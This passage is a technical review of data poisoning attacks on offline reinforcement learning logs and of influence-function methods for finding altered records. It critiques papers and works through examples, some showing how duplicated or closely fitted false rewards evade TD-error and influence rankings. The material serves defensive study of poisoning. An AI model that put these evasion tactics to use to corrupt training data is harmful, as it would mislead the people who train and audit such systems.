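Lobo and colleagues describe one set of plots as Gridworld results in the text but as HIV results in the caption. They add in the caption that ranked selection did best at nearly every size of change. If the plots do show HIV results, this is hard to reconcile with their remark that the selection made very little difference on HIV.

They also tried two standard outlier detectors on logs that again had 5% of their records altered. Isolation Forest flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest of the data. In the attack on doubly robust estimation, it flagged every altered record in Cancer, along with 26% of the unaltered ones. In a log of 15,000 transitions, a reviewer would have to check about 4,450 records to find the 750 poisoned ones, a precision of 17%. In HIV, the detector found 47% of the altered records and flagged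 16% of the others. In Gridworld, it found all the altered records but also flagged 90% of the unaltered ones. The other detector, Local Outlier Factor, compares the density of the data around a record with the density around its neighbours. It found no more than 8% of the altered records in any of the three tasks.

Lobo and colleagues conclude that the altered records are not easy to distinguish from the originals. That seems too pessimistic for Cancer, where the reviewer could have skipped 70% of the log without missing any altered records. But neither detector uses influence, and the researchers do not report recomputing influence scores on an altered log to check whether the altered records rank near the top.

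### TD error in place of influence

Influence scores are hard to compute for deep value models. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an unreviewed December 2025 technical report by Qiu, Zhao and Li, uses the size of the TD error instead. Zhou, Man and colleagues had already selected transitions this way in *Stealthy data poisoning attack method on offline reinforcement learning in unmanned systems*, and reported that altering 1% of the data cut an agent's performance by 84%.

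Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to walk. One of the four learning methods they attacked was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which keeps its value estimates low for actions that the log does not support. They trained a policy on each altered log and measured its total reward in the unaltered simulator, averaged over five runs. In the setting where the attack did most damage, the results for CQL were:

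| Data used for training | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Unaltered log | 3,718 |
| Random changes to random records | 3,152 |
| Targeted changes to random records | 2,129 |
| Targeted changes to records with high TD error | 929 |
| Proposed allocation, with larger changes where TD error is larger | 681 |

Choosing records by TD error lowered the reward by 1,200 more than choosing them at random. The proposed allocation, the report's main contribution, lowered it by only another 248.

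Across the four learning methods and seven settings, corrupting records with high TD error did more damage than corrupting random ones in 25 of 28 comparisons. The three exceptions all involve implicit Q-learning, a method that avoids estimating values for actions outside the log. In one of them, corrupting random records lowered the reward from 1,779 to 1,564, while corrupting high-TD-error records lowered it only to 1,715. The ranking is a useful guide to damage for most of these learners, though apparently not for all.

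Qiu and colleagues say that their allocation beats the simpler attack on high-TD-error records in every configuration, but in one CQL setting the simpler attack reduced the reward to 859 and theirs only to 924. They give no measure of variation between runs, so the difference of 65 could be noise. They also say the experiments included two other simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, but give results only for Walker2d.

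According to the abstract, the altered data evade "state-of-the-art statistical and spectral defenses", but the report contains no detection test. The experiments measure only the reward of the trained policy, so they provide no evidence about how hard the altered data are to detect.

Other rankings may predict damage better than TD error. *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the actions in a trajectory by their estimated contribution, without using rewards. It reports more damage than earlier poisoning methods achieved.

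### What the shortcut leaves out

Qiu and colleagues justify the use of TD error with the influence function. Write δ for the TD error, and Q for the value that the model predicts for the record. With the target held fixed, the loss ½δ² has the gradient −δ∇Q. Giving the record a little extra weight therefore shifts the parameters in proportion to

H⁻¹ ∇Q δ.

The ranking uses only δ. It omits the inverse Hessian H⁻¹, which takes too much computation for a deep network, and ∇Q, on the grounds that its size "varies smoothly". But the ranking is reliable only if the omitted factors are roughly equal for all records, and a quantity can vary smoothly and still be a hundred times larger in one part of the log than in another.

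Linear regression shows how much those factors matter. *Optimal Sub-sampling with Influence Functions* (2017) gives a record's influence on its own prediction as its error multiplied by its leverage. Two records with the same error and leverages of 0.9 and 0.01 would tie in a ranking by error, although one has 90 times the influence of the other. Qiu and colleagues call their high-error records "leverage points", which is misleading because leverage in regression depends on a record's inputs, not its outcome. A record with high leverage often has a small error because it pulls the fit towards itself.

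Keeping the inverse Hessian does not guarantee the right order either, because first-order estimates understate the effect of high-leverage records. *Most Influential Subset Selection* proves that the wrong record can rank first, even though the estimates may correlate well with the true effects.

The derivation also doesn't match the attack, because it concerns a change in a record's weight, whereas the attacker changes the record's contents. If the attacker edits the reward slightly, the gradient −δ∇Q changes by −∇Q per unit of reward, which doesn't depend on δ. To first order, the edit therefore moves the parameters equally far whether the record's TD error was large or small. Edits to states are more complicated, and large edits may behave differently. Still, the Walker2d results are better read as an experimental finding than as confirmation of the theory.

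### A false reward that the model has fitted

TD error can also fail as a way to find poison that is already in the log. Suppose the log contains an action only once, with a false reward of −9, and the episode ends there. The value model has a separate number θ for this action. A ridge penalty, which pulls values towards zero, has a strength of 0.1, so training minimises

½(θ + 9)² + ½ × 0.1 × θ².

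The minimum is at θ = −9/1.1 = −8.18. The TD error there is −9 − (−8.18) = −0.82, which is small enough to look harmless because the model has almost reproduced the false reward.

The gradient of the record's loss is 0.82 and the curvature is 1.1, so the first-order estimate of the effect of removing the record is 0.82/1.1, or +0.74. Removing the record leaves only the penalty, so the value returns to 0 and the true effect is +8.18, eleven times the estimate. The record's leverage is 1/1.1 = 0.91. Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage, as in the linear removal formula, gives the true effect.

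If the data also includes twenty honest records of a second action, ten with a reward of 0 and ten with a reward of 2, the model gives that action a value of about 1. Each of these twenty records then has a TD error of about 1 in size. A reviewer who sorted by TD error would read all twenty before reaching the false record, yet deleting any one of them changes the second action's value by only about 0.05. Sorting by each record's first-order influence on its own action's value would put the false record first, at 0.74, even though that estimate is far too small.

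This advantage depends on the strength of the penalty. At 0.001 instead of 0.1, the model fits the false reward almost perfectly. The TD error falls to −0.009 and the first-order estimate to about +0.009, while the true effect rises to +8.99. The false record comes last in both rankings. A deep value model with many parameters may fit an unusual record just as closely, and Rubinstein and Hopkins designed their rescaled scores for such closely fitted records.

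Even an exact removal effect can miss the poison if the attacker enters the false record twice. Return to the penalty of 0.1. With two copies, the value of the action is −18/2.1 = −8.57. Deleting one copy raises it by just 0.39, because the other still holds it down, but deleting both raises it by 8.57. *Most Influential Subset Selection* gives the general rule. If a log holds c copies of a record, each with leverage h, then deleting them all has

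c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of deleting one. Here c is 2 and h is 0.476, so the ratio is 22. A reviewer who refitted the model after each single deletion would still see little reason to suspect either copy.

### Before and after the attack

The attacker ranks the records before altering them. The reviewer sees only the altered log and a model trained on it, and the alteration may have changed the ranking.

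In the log with nine rewards of 1 and one of −9, the −9 could instead be an accurate record of a patient's collapse. That record has by far the largest TD error and removal effect. If an attacker hides the danger by changing the −9 to 1, the value of the action rises to 1. All ten records then look the same, each with a TD error and a removal effect of zero, so the record that ranked first before the attack can no longer be picked out.

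The reverse happened in the original version of this example, where changing a 1 to −9 put an unremarkable record at the top of both rankings.

Evidence that altering highly ranked records does the most damage therefore doesn't show that a reviewer will later find the altered records by ranking the log again. Neither Lobo and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues tested this, which would have required ranking the altered logs and counting the poisoned records near the top. Their results are more useful to someone who still has a log they trust and wants to decide which records to back up or verify first. But the HIV experiments suggest that altering the records left unprotected may do nearly as much damage.

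## How influence estimates compare with retraining in deep networks

Qiu and colleagues left the inverse Hessian out of their ranking to save computation. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Researchers have developed several approximations that need less computation and tested them mostly on image classifiers and language models. They usually test an approximation by deleting records, retraining the model and comparing the actual change with the predicted one.

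### Computing scores without the full Hessian

The Hessian of a deep network may not have an inverse at all. Where the loss is flat in some direction, the curvature is zero and its inverse is infinite. Koh and Liang dealt with this by damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Later work usually also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which drops the second derivatives of the network's outputs and so has no negative curvature under the usual losses. The influence score becomes

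(1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Damping has the largest effect in flat directions, where the loss has little curvature. With λ = 0.001, the inverse curvature hardly changes in a direction with curvature 1, but it falls from 10,000 to about 909 in a direction with curvature 0.0001. The gradient of a lone false record often lies in a flat direction, because few other records constrain the model there, so heavy damping could make the record's estimated influence too small to detect.

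The conjugate gradient method starts with a guess at (G + λI)⁻¹∇f and improves it until multiplying the guess by the damped matrix, G + λI, gives ∇f. It only needs to multiply the matrix by vectors, which a computer can do without writing the matrix out. The matrix must be symmetric and positive definite, meaning that the quadratic function it defines curves upwards in every direction.

Koh and Liang also used LiSSA, which sums a series. For a number a between 0 and 1,

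1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …,

and the same holds for a suitably scaled matrix. At a = 0.5, ten terms give 1.998 instead of 2. At a = 0.01, they give only 9.6 instead of 100. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping the series early acts like extra damping, and that a good answer can take thousands of steps.

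EK-FAC replaces the curvature matrix with one that is easier to invert. It ignores curvature between layers, which leaves one block per layer. Within each layer, it treats the inputs as independent of the gradients at the outputs, so the block factors into two small matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a block with a trillion entries, but each factor has only a million entries. EK-FAC then finds the main directions of the factors and corrects the curvature along each one. This makes it practical to compute scores for language models with billions of parameters, as in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). However, the simplifications introduce a bias that extra computation does not remove.

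TRAK shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which can reduce millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. The curvature matrix for the shortened gradients is small enough to invert. TRAK usually averages its scores over several trained models.

TracIn estimates a record's influence on a target without inverting the Hessian. At each of several checkpoints saved during training, it multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the record's gradient and the target's gradient, then sums the results. A record scores highly if training on it moved the model in a direction that changed the target. The sum does not account for later training that undoes that movement.

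### The linear datamodeling score

Deleting one record may change a deep network less than retraining it with a different random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Researchers therefore often test influence scores on groups of records. The most common measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

Wang and colleagues compute the LDS by drawing 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training records. For each subset, they train networks with several seeds, average the measured value of the attribution target, and add up the influence scores of the subset's records. The LDS is the rank correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 averages. A score of 1 means that the influence method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means that its ranking was no better than chance. They average the LDS over 100 test cases. For the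 language model GPT-2, the procedure required fine-tuning 1,000 models.

One can also compute the LDS by deleting a small share of the data and predicting the change, as Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) do in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. Through a series of approximations, they reduce the LDS to the correlation between a method's scores for individual records and the exact first-order scores.

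This reduction shows that a method can have a high LDS and still be badly wrong about one record. Suppose 999 honest records have influence scores with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and one poisoned record has a score of 10. If a method estimates every honest score exactly but gives the poisoned record a score of 0, its estimates still have a correlation of √(999/1,099) ≈ 0.95 with the true scores. The LDS measures accuracy over the whole dataset, so it can be high even when a reviewer who reads only the top of the ranking would miss the poisoned record.

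### Accuracy falls in larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence scores one record at a time. They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

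They then tested image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest influence scores, deleted each in turn and continued training from the existing parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. In the table of rank correlations, "hardest" is the test image with the highest loss and "median" is one with a typical loss.

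| Network | MNIST, hardest | MNIST, median | MNIST, hardest, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, hardest | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, hardest, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
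| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small convolutional network, with only 2,600 parameters, is the only network with high correlations for both MNIST test images. Correlations for ResNet-50, the deepest network, never exceed 0.36. Weight decay helps less consistently than the Iris result suggests, since three of the five networks did better without it on CIFAR-10. With 40 records per test, a correlation below about 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

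Accuracy also depends on how influential the records are. In another test of the small network, scores for the most influential images were fairly accurate for many test images, but scores for images at the 30th percentile of influence were much less accurate. This matters when an attacker makes many small changes, because each altered record may have only a modest score.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. Basu and colleagues doubt that retraining gives a reliable answer at this scale. When they trained for two more epochs (passes through the data) without deleting any images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. If they had deleted an image first and compared the result with the original network, they would have attributed that change to the deletion.

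### What influence functions approximate

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between an influence estimate and the result of retraining a network from scratch into five parts.

The first difference between influence estimates and retraining is the warm-start gap. An influence function describes a small shift from the trained parameters, while retraining from scratch starts from the initial parameters. A deep network's loss has many minima, so the two can end at different minima.

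Damping causes the proximity gap. Adding λ to the curvature has the same effect as penalising movement away from the trained parameters, and actual retraining has no such penalty.

The non-convergence gap arises because training often stops before the loss reaches a minimum. In the earlier log with nine rewards of 1 and one of −9, suppose training stops at θ = 0.5 instead of the mean, 0. Deleting the −9 and training to the end gives θ = 1, so the deletion appears to raise θ by 0.5. But training to the end on the full log would have given θ = 0, so the deletion actually raises θ by 1. The influence estimate is (1/10) × 9.5 = +0.95, which is much closer to the actual effect than to the apparent one.

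The other two differences are errors in the calculation. Linearization error comes from treating a deletion as an infinitesimal change, and solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian product.

Bae and colleagues measured these differences by deleting 20 random training records, one at a time, and retraining under a series of objectives that each added one of the differences. They recorded how far the network's outputs moved from one objective to the next. For ResNet-20 on MNIST, the first three gaps were 4.4, 4.1 and 4.9, while the linearization error was 0.001 and the solver error was 0.002. For a two-layer language model, the gaps were 57.9, 30.8 and 61.7, and the two errors were 5.0 and 3.3. For logistic regression, all five values were zero to three decimal places.

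The three gaps therefore explain most of the mismatch, though not all of them are large in every network. In AlexNet on MNIST, the proximity gap was 0.001, smaller than the solver error of 0.013.

An influence function is closer to a quantity that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write θˢ for the trained parameters, and yᵢ(θ) for the prediction on record i. With squared error, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

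(1/n) Σ ½(yᵢ(θ) − yᵢ(θˢ))² − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term keeps every prediction near the trained network's own prediction, the second raises the loss on the removed record, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. In the example where training stopped at θ = 0.5, with no damping, the minimum is at θ = 1.56. This is a shift of +1.06, while the influence estimate is +0.95, and the difference of 0.11 is linearization error.

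The table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and each kind of retraining on MNIST.

| Network | From scratch | From trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These correlations with ordinary retraining are lower than many of those Basu and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Bae and colleagues deleted random records, most of which would have had little effect, instead of the most influential ones. The agreement with the PBRF is also uneven, and is only 0.52 for LeNet.

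Influence scores that fail to predict the results of retraining can still help find bad records. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small version of MNIST and ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, so roughly 40% of the images in that group were mislabelled. But they compared this only with checking images at random, and ranking by training loss might have done as well. The errors were also random, as in Koh and Liang's email test, rather than chosen to escape notice.

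### Better estimates since 2025

Wang and colleagues reduced solver error with ASTRA, which refines EK-FAC's answer with a few hundred steps of a series like LiSSA's, using EK-FAC to speed up progress in flat directions. ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged the scores over networks trained with different seeds. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. The LDS fell when they kept only the directions with high curvature, which confirms that the flat directions contain useful information.

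A second approach follows the training process itself. Let s be the estimated shift in the parameters from removing record z. It starts at zero, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes it to

s_new = (I − ηH) s + (η/n) ∇L(z, θ).

H and the gradient are evaluated at that step's parameters. The last term is the change from removing the record's gradient at that step. The factor (I − ηH) accounts for the other records, whose gradients counteract earlier changes most strongly in directions where the loss curves sharply. If training stays at a minimum for long enough, s converges to (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), the ordinary influence estimate. Leaving out ηH gives a sum much like TracIn's.

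*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) also derives influence functions as a limit of differentiating through training, without assuming a convex loss. This gives some justification for using them in deep networks, though not when training stops early.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards from the attribution target, applying the chain rule through every training step. This gives the exact first-order scores of all records for that target in one pass. Saving the network after every step would take too much memory, so the algorithm saves occasional checkpoints and repeats the steps between them. *GUILD* (2026) explains this procedure and applies the method to policies that learn by imitation.

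The table compares recent scores.

| Method | Network and data | Data left out | Seeds | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 50% | Averaged | 0.25 |
| ASTRA, averaged over networks | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 50% | Averaged | 0.6 |
| Earlier methods tested against MAGIC | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | Fixed | 0.25 |
| MAGIC | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | Fixed | 0.96 |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, instruction data | 1% | Fixed | 0.97 |

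The scores for ASTRA and MAGIC are not directly comparable. To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed much less data, which keeps linearization error small, and repeated each training run with the same starting parameters and data order. Their method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in a record's weight. They note that many standard training procedures do not, although one can often find a smooth substitute.

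The other drawback is that each attribution target needs its own backward pass, which takes about as much computation as training. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by applying each one to a weighted combination of targets and estimating the separate scores from the results. They report better results than existing methods with the same amount of computation, for ResNet-9 and for a language model with 92 million parameters.

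### Random seeds limit what anyone can predict

Fixing the seed removes variation that no attribution method can explain. Suppose the effect of removing a record has a standard deviation of 0.1 across records, and the result of the same training run has a standard deviation of 1 across seeds. Even perfect estimates would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the results of retraining once without each record. Averaging 100 retrainings per record would cut the seed noise to 0.1 and raise the best possible correlation to 0.71.

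Fixing the seed makes sense when a reviewer is investigating why a particular robot failed, because the reviewer needs the effect of a record on that robot's network. Cleaning a log for future training instead requires the average effect over new runs, which Ilyas and Engstrom suggest estimating by repeating their calculation with several seeds.

A record's average effect across training runs can miss some kinds of damage. Suppose a false record makes half of the runs overvalue an action by 1 and the other half undervalue it by 1. Its average effect is zero, but it makes the result of any single run much less reliable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose scoring records by their effect on the whole distribution of outcomes, which can detect records of this kind.

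The effect of removing a group of records is also difficult to estimate. Both LDS and MAGIC predict it by adding the scores of the group's members. Bae and colleagues found that linearization error rose sharply as they removed more data, and *Under the Influence* (2026) lists missed group effects among the reasons influence functions may fail in language models. The two copies of a false reward in the previous section are the smallest example of this problem, since each hides the effect of removing the other.

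### A value model does not minimise a fixed loss

The tests so far use networks trained on fixed labels. In value learning, a record's target includes the model's own estimate of the next state's value, so the target changes as the model learns.

Write Q for the model's prediction on a record, Q′ for its value at the next state with the evaluated policy's action, and δ = r + γQ′ − Q for the signed TD error. Each training step treats the target as fixed and moves Q towards it. The training steps balance when

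Σ δ ∇Q = 0,

with the sum over all records. This is a fixed-point equation. It resembles the condition for a minimum, but the left-hand side is generally not the gradient of any loss.

To find the effect of removing record j, multiply the equation by −1 and give the record a little extra weight ε:

−Σ δ ∇Q − ε δⱼ ∇Qⱼ = 0.

Let Δ be the resulting shift in the parameters. The shift changes δ by (γ∇Q′ − ∇Q)ᵀΔ and ∇Q by (∇²Q)Δ, where ∇²Q is the matrix of second derivatives of Q. To first order, the equation becomes

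MΔ − ε δⱼ ∇Qⱼ = 0, with M = Σ [∇Q (∇Q − γ∇Q′)ᵀ − δ ∇²Q].

Removing the record means setting ε = −1, so

Δ ≈ −M⁻¹ ∇Qⱼ δⱼ.

The estimated change in an attribution target f is ∇fᵀΔ. M replaces the Hessian here. In a linear model, ∇Q is the feature vector and ∇²Q is zero, so M becomes the matrix C and the estimate reduces to the first-order part of the earlier formula for linear value models.

The chain of two states shows what goes wrong with fixed targets. State A has one record leading to B, and B has four records, including the −7. Ordering the parameters as A then B gives

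M = [[1, −0.9], [0, 4]].

With fixed targets, the −0.9 disappears, and the estimated effect on A of deleting the −7 is 0. With M, the first-order estimate is +1.35, as before.

Unlike a Hessian, M is not symmetric, because B affects A's target but A does not affect B's. Averaging M with its transpose would make it symmetric but would lower the estimate for A from 1.35 to 0.71.

M may also fail to be positive definite. With ten records of A leading to B and only one of B,

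M = [[10, −9], [0, 1]].

For the direction v = (1, 2), vᵀMv = 10 − 18 + 4 = −4. Value training still converges in this example because both eigenvalues of M are positive, but conjugate gradients are not suitable for such a matrix. Dropping the second derivatives, as Gauss-Newton does, does not help because they are already zero here. EK-FAC builds a symmetric matrix from the gradients, so applying it to the loss with fixed targets would leave out the link from B to A. A series like LiSSA's can still work if its steps are small enough and every eigenvalue of M has a positive real part.

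The problem does not arise for Bellman residual minimization, one of the methods that Lobo and colleagues attacked. This method minimises an ordinary loss, so the Hessian is symmetric and the usual influence function applies. But influence scores for a value model trained this way may not hold for one trained differently.

### Moving targets in deep reinforcement learning

Many deep value learners compute their targets with a target network, a delayed copy of the model. While the copy stays fixed, the loss is an ordinary regression loss, but the deleted record has already affected the copy. In the chain, suppose the copy starts with every value at zero and changes only after each full regression. The estimated effect of the −7 on A is 0 after the first regression and +1.35 after the second. An influence function for the last regression alone would give 0 both times. The fixed-point formula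 gives the right first-order effect only once the model and its copy match and training has converged.

Many learners also compute a state's target from the highest action value in the next state, and a small change can alter which action has that value. Suppose the model values two actions at 5 and 4.9, but would value the second at 5.9 without a false record. Deleting that record raises the maximum from 5 to 5.9 and, with γ = 0.9, raises the previous state's target by 0.81. The first-order formula predicts no change through this target because it differentiates only the value of the action that is currently best. An attacker who pushes a good action's value just below the runner-up's could therefore do damage that the formula misses.

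Conservative Q-learning keeps its value estimates low by adding a penalty to the loss. For each record, the penalty is proportional to

log Σₐ exp Q(x, a) − Q(x, logged action).

Because of the penalty, even a record with no TD error affects the model, though a ranking by TD error would put it last. If a state has two actions with equal values and the penalty has a weight of 1, the penalty raises the logged action's value as strongly as a TD error of 0.5 would. An influence formula therefore has to include the penalty in both the record's gradient and the matrix M.

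Some offline methods train a policy alongside the value model. A false reward changes the values, which change the policy's actions, and those actions change the targets for the values. An influence estimate that holds the policy fixed omits this feedback. The correct first-order estimate solves one set of equations for both networks, including the effect of each on the other. Training may also stop before the policy has fully adjusted to the values, which creates another non-convergence gap between the estimate and retraining.

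In offline learning, the learner does not change the log. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes the effect of a change when the same later data is replayed from its effect when the altered learner collects new data. The two effects are the same when the learner cannot affect the data, but the paper gives an example of online learning in which they have opposite signs. A score from a fixed log could therefore have the wrong sign for a system that keeps collecting its own data.

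Bae and colleagues measured the five gaps and errors in networks with fixed training labels, so their figures do not carry over to value models. The effects of moving targets, switching actions, penalties and a changing policy follow from the equations and small examples here, but their size in a trained deep value model is inferred.

Differentiating through training avoids some of these problems because it needs no fixed point. It can track the model, its delayed copy and the policy together, and include the penalty at every step. But the estimate is still first-order, so it can miss the effect of a deletion that changes which action has the highest value.

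## Following a record's effect through training in control tasks

Some influence estimates follow a record's effect through training. In reinforcement learning, researchers have tested these estimates mainly on agents that collect their own data in simulated control tasks, so only some of the findings apply to a fixed log.

### One omission, many updates

The recursion in the previous section omits a record from every update. To follow a single use instead, suppose an update takes a batch of b records, with learning rate η. Omitting record z from that batch shifts the new parameters by

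Δ = (η/b) ∇L(z, θ).

Each later update multiplies the shift by the same factor as before, with H now the curvature of the loss on that update's batch:

Δ_new = (I − ηH) Δ.

If training used the record several times, each use adds a new shift.

The earlier log has nine rewards of 1 and one of −9, and the model has settled at 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, omitting the −9 from one update raises the model's value by (0.5/10) × 9 = 0.45. Because the curvature is 1, each later update on the full log halves this shift, to 0.225, then about 0.11. Adding up the remaining shifts from omitting the −9 at every update gives a total that approaches 0.9, the ordinary influence estimate.

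In a flat direction the multiplier is 1, so the shift stays the same size. Where the loss curves downwards, as it can in a deep network, the shift grows. With a curvature of −1 and the same learning rate, ten updates multiply it by 58. TracIn leaves out the multiplier, so it treats every direction as flat.

The multiplier can also reverse the sign of a record's influence. Suppose omitting a record shifts two parameters, and the first shift raises the target by 3 while the second lowers it by 1. The immediate effect is +2. If each later update halves the first shift and leaves the second alone, the effect is +0.5 after one update and −0.25 after two, and it approaches −1 as updates continue.

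### Scoring records within one round

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, measured only the short-run effect. They studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online method that works in rounds. In each round, the agent runs its current policy, stores the resulting records in a buffer and updates the policy on them several times. It then collects a new buffer. Each record includes an advantage estimate, which approximates how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. PPO makes an action more likely if its estimate is positive and less likely if it is negative.

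They gave each record a TracIn score for the round that used it. Their attribution target, a stand-in for total reward, multiplies each action's log-probability by its advantage estimate and averages the results over the buffer. A negative score means that training on the record pushes the policy toward a lower value of this target.

The researchers examined FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a small grid, to see what the most harmful records had in common. They ran the policy many times from each logged state and action to approximate the true advantage. Many of the records with the most negative scores had advantage estimates with the wrong sign and large errors. Nobody had tampered with these records. The learner computes the advantage from a value model it is still training, so a record can harm training even when its state, action and reward are all correct.

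Dropping some of the records with negative scores in each round let agents match standard PPO in 20% to 67% fewer rounds across six tasks. Dropping a similar number at random did worse than dropping none. The reported gains are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several discard rates and reported the best. They also applied the filter while training a language model to produce less toxic text, and cut total running time to about a quarter.

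Using the same buffer for the target and the scores would be risky if the log is poisoned. Suppose ten records contain the same good action, and false rewards have given six of them an advantage of −1, while the four unaltered records have +1. The average advantage is −0.2, so the target favours making the action less likely. The four unaltered records then get negative scores, and the filter would remove them before the false ones.

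### When short-run and long-run influence disagree

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extended this work to several rounds. They first removed individual records in LunarLander, where an agent steers a spacecraft to a landing, and measured the effect on the target after different numbers of rounds. Two records that helped steady the craft appeared harmful at first but proved beneficial later. They also report reversals in the other direction, and find that one-round scores tend to overrate records from late in an episode. These examples show that the sign of a record's effect can change, but not how often it does.

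In online learning, a record can have a delayed effect in two ways. One is the chain of updates. The other is that a changed policy collects different data in later rounds. RL-IF adds a term for this:

Δ_new = (I − ηH) Δ + B Δ₀, with B = −(η/b) Σ ∇L(x, θ) ∇log P(x | θ)ᵀ.

Δ₀ is the shift at the start of the round, when the agent collected the buffer, and P(x | θ) is the probability of collecting record x. If the shift makes x more likely, the extra term gives x's gradient more weight. The term applies only to rounds after the one that used the omitted record.

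To test the scores, Liu and colleagues trained two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, with a version of PPO that penalises large changes in the policy. They retrained 32 times without each of 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, letting the agent collect new data during retraining. The table gives the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, with standard errors over three seeds.

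| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF without the data-collection term | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

RL-IF has the higher average on both robots, but it leads TracIn by less than two standard errors on each. All the scores are far below 1, probably in part because the agent's data varied from run to run. The size of the subsets may also have lowered them. In the paper's other experiments on these robots, one round collects 4,096 records. If this test used the same setting, each subset was half the data in its two rounds, which is a large deletion for a first-order estimate.

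Leaving out the data-collection term made almost no difference, but with two rounds, a changed policy has only one chance to collect different data. In FrozenLake the term did seem to matter, even over two rounds. The researchers correlated scores there with the effects of removing single records and got 0.69 for full RL-IF, 0.46 without the term and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, which is too large to rank them reliably. The learning rate in FrozenLake was 50 times as high as for the two robots, so a small shift in the policy has more effect on later training.

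They also used the scores to filter data over windows of up to five rounds, dropping a share of the records that scored as harmful. Across six tasks, this reduced the data needed to match standard PPO by an average of 43%. The time savings were smaller because the method trains on each window twice, and on Ant and FrozenLake it took slightly longer than standard PPO. On HalfCheetah, dropping half or all of the records that scored as harmful led to a lower final reward than dropping none. Even setting aside whether anyone has altered a record, a harmful score alone is therefore not enough reason to delete it.

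### What carries over to a fixed log

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes a record's effect when the later data stay the same from its effect when new data are collected. In offline learning the policy collects no data, so B is zero and the two effects are equal.

For online learning, the paper shows in a simple two-action problem that the difference shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the policy keeps trying both actions. Its explanation of how the two effects can have opposite signs appears to be wrong. It relies on a reward of zero steering the learner towards the better action, but the paper's update rule multiplies each step by the reward, so a reward of zero would change nothing.

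Liu and colleagues came closest to testing a fixed log when they removed a record and kept the later data the same. RL-IF agreed well with retraining over one to five rounds, and the agreement declined slowly as the number of rounds grew. TracIn agreed well only over one round. This test supports the update-by-update method better than the LDS results do, because it removes the noise of collecting new data.

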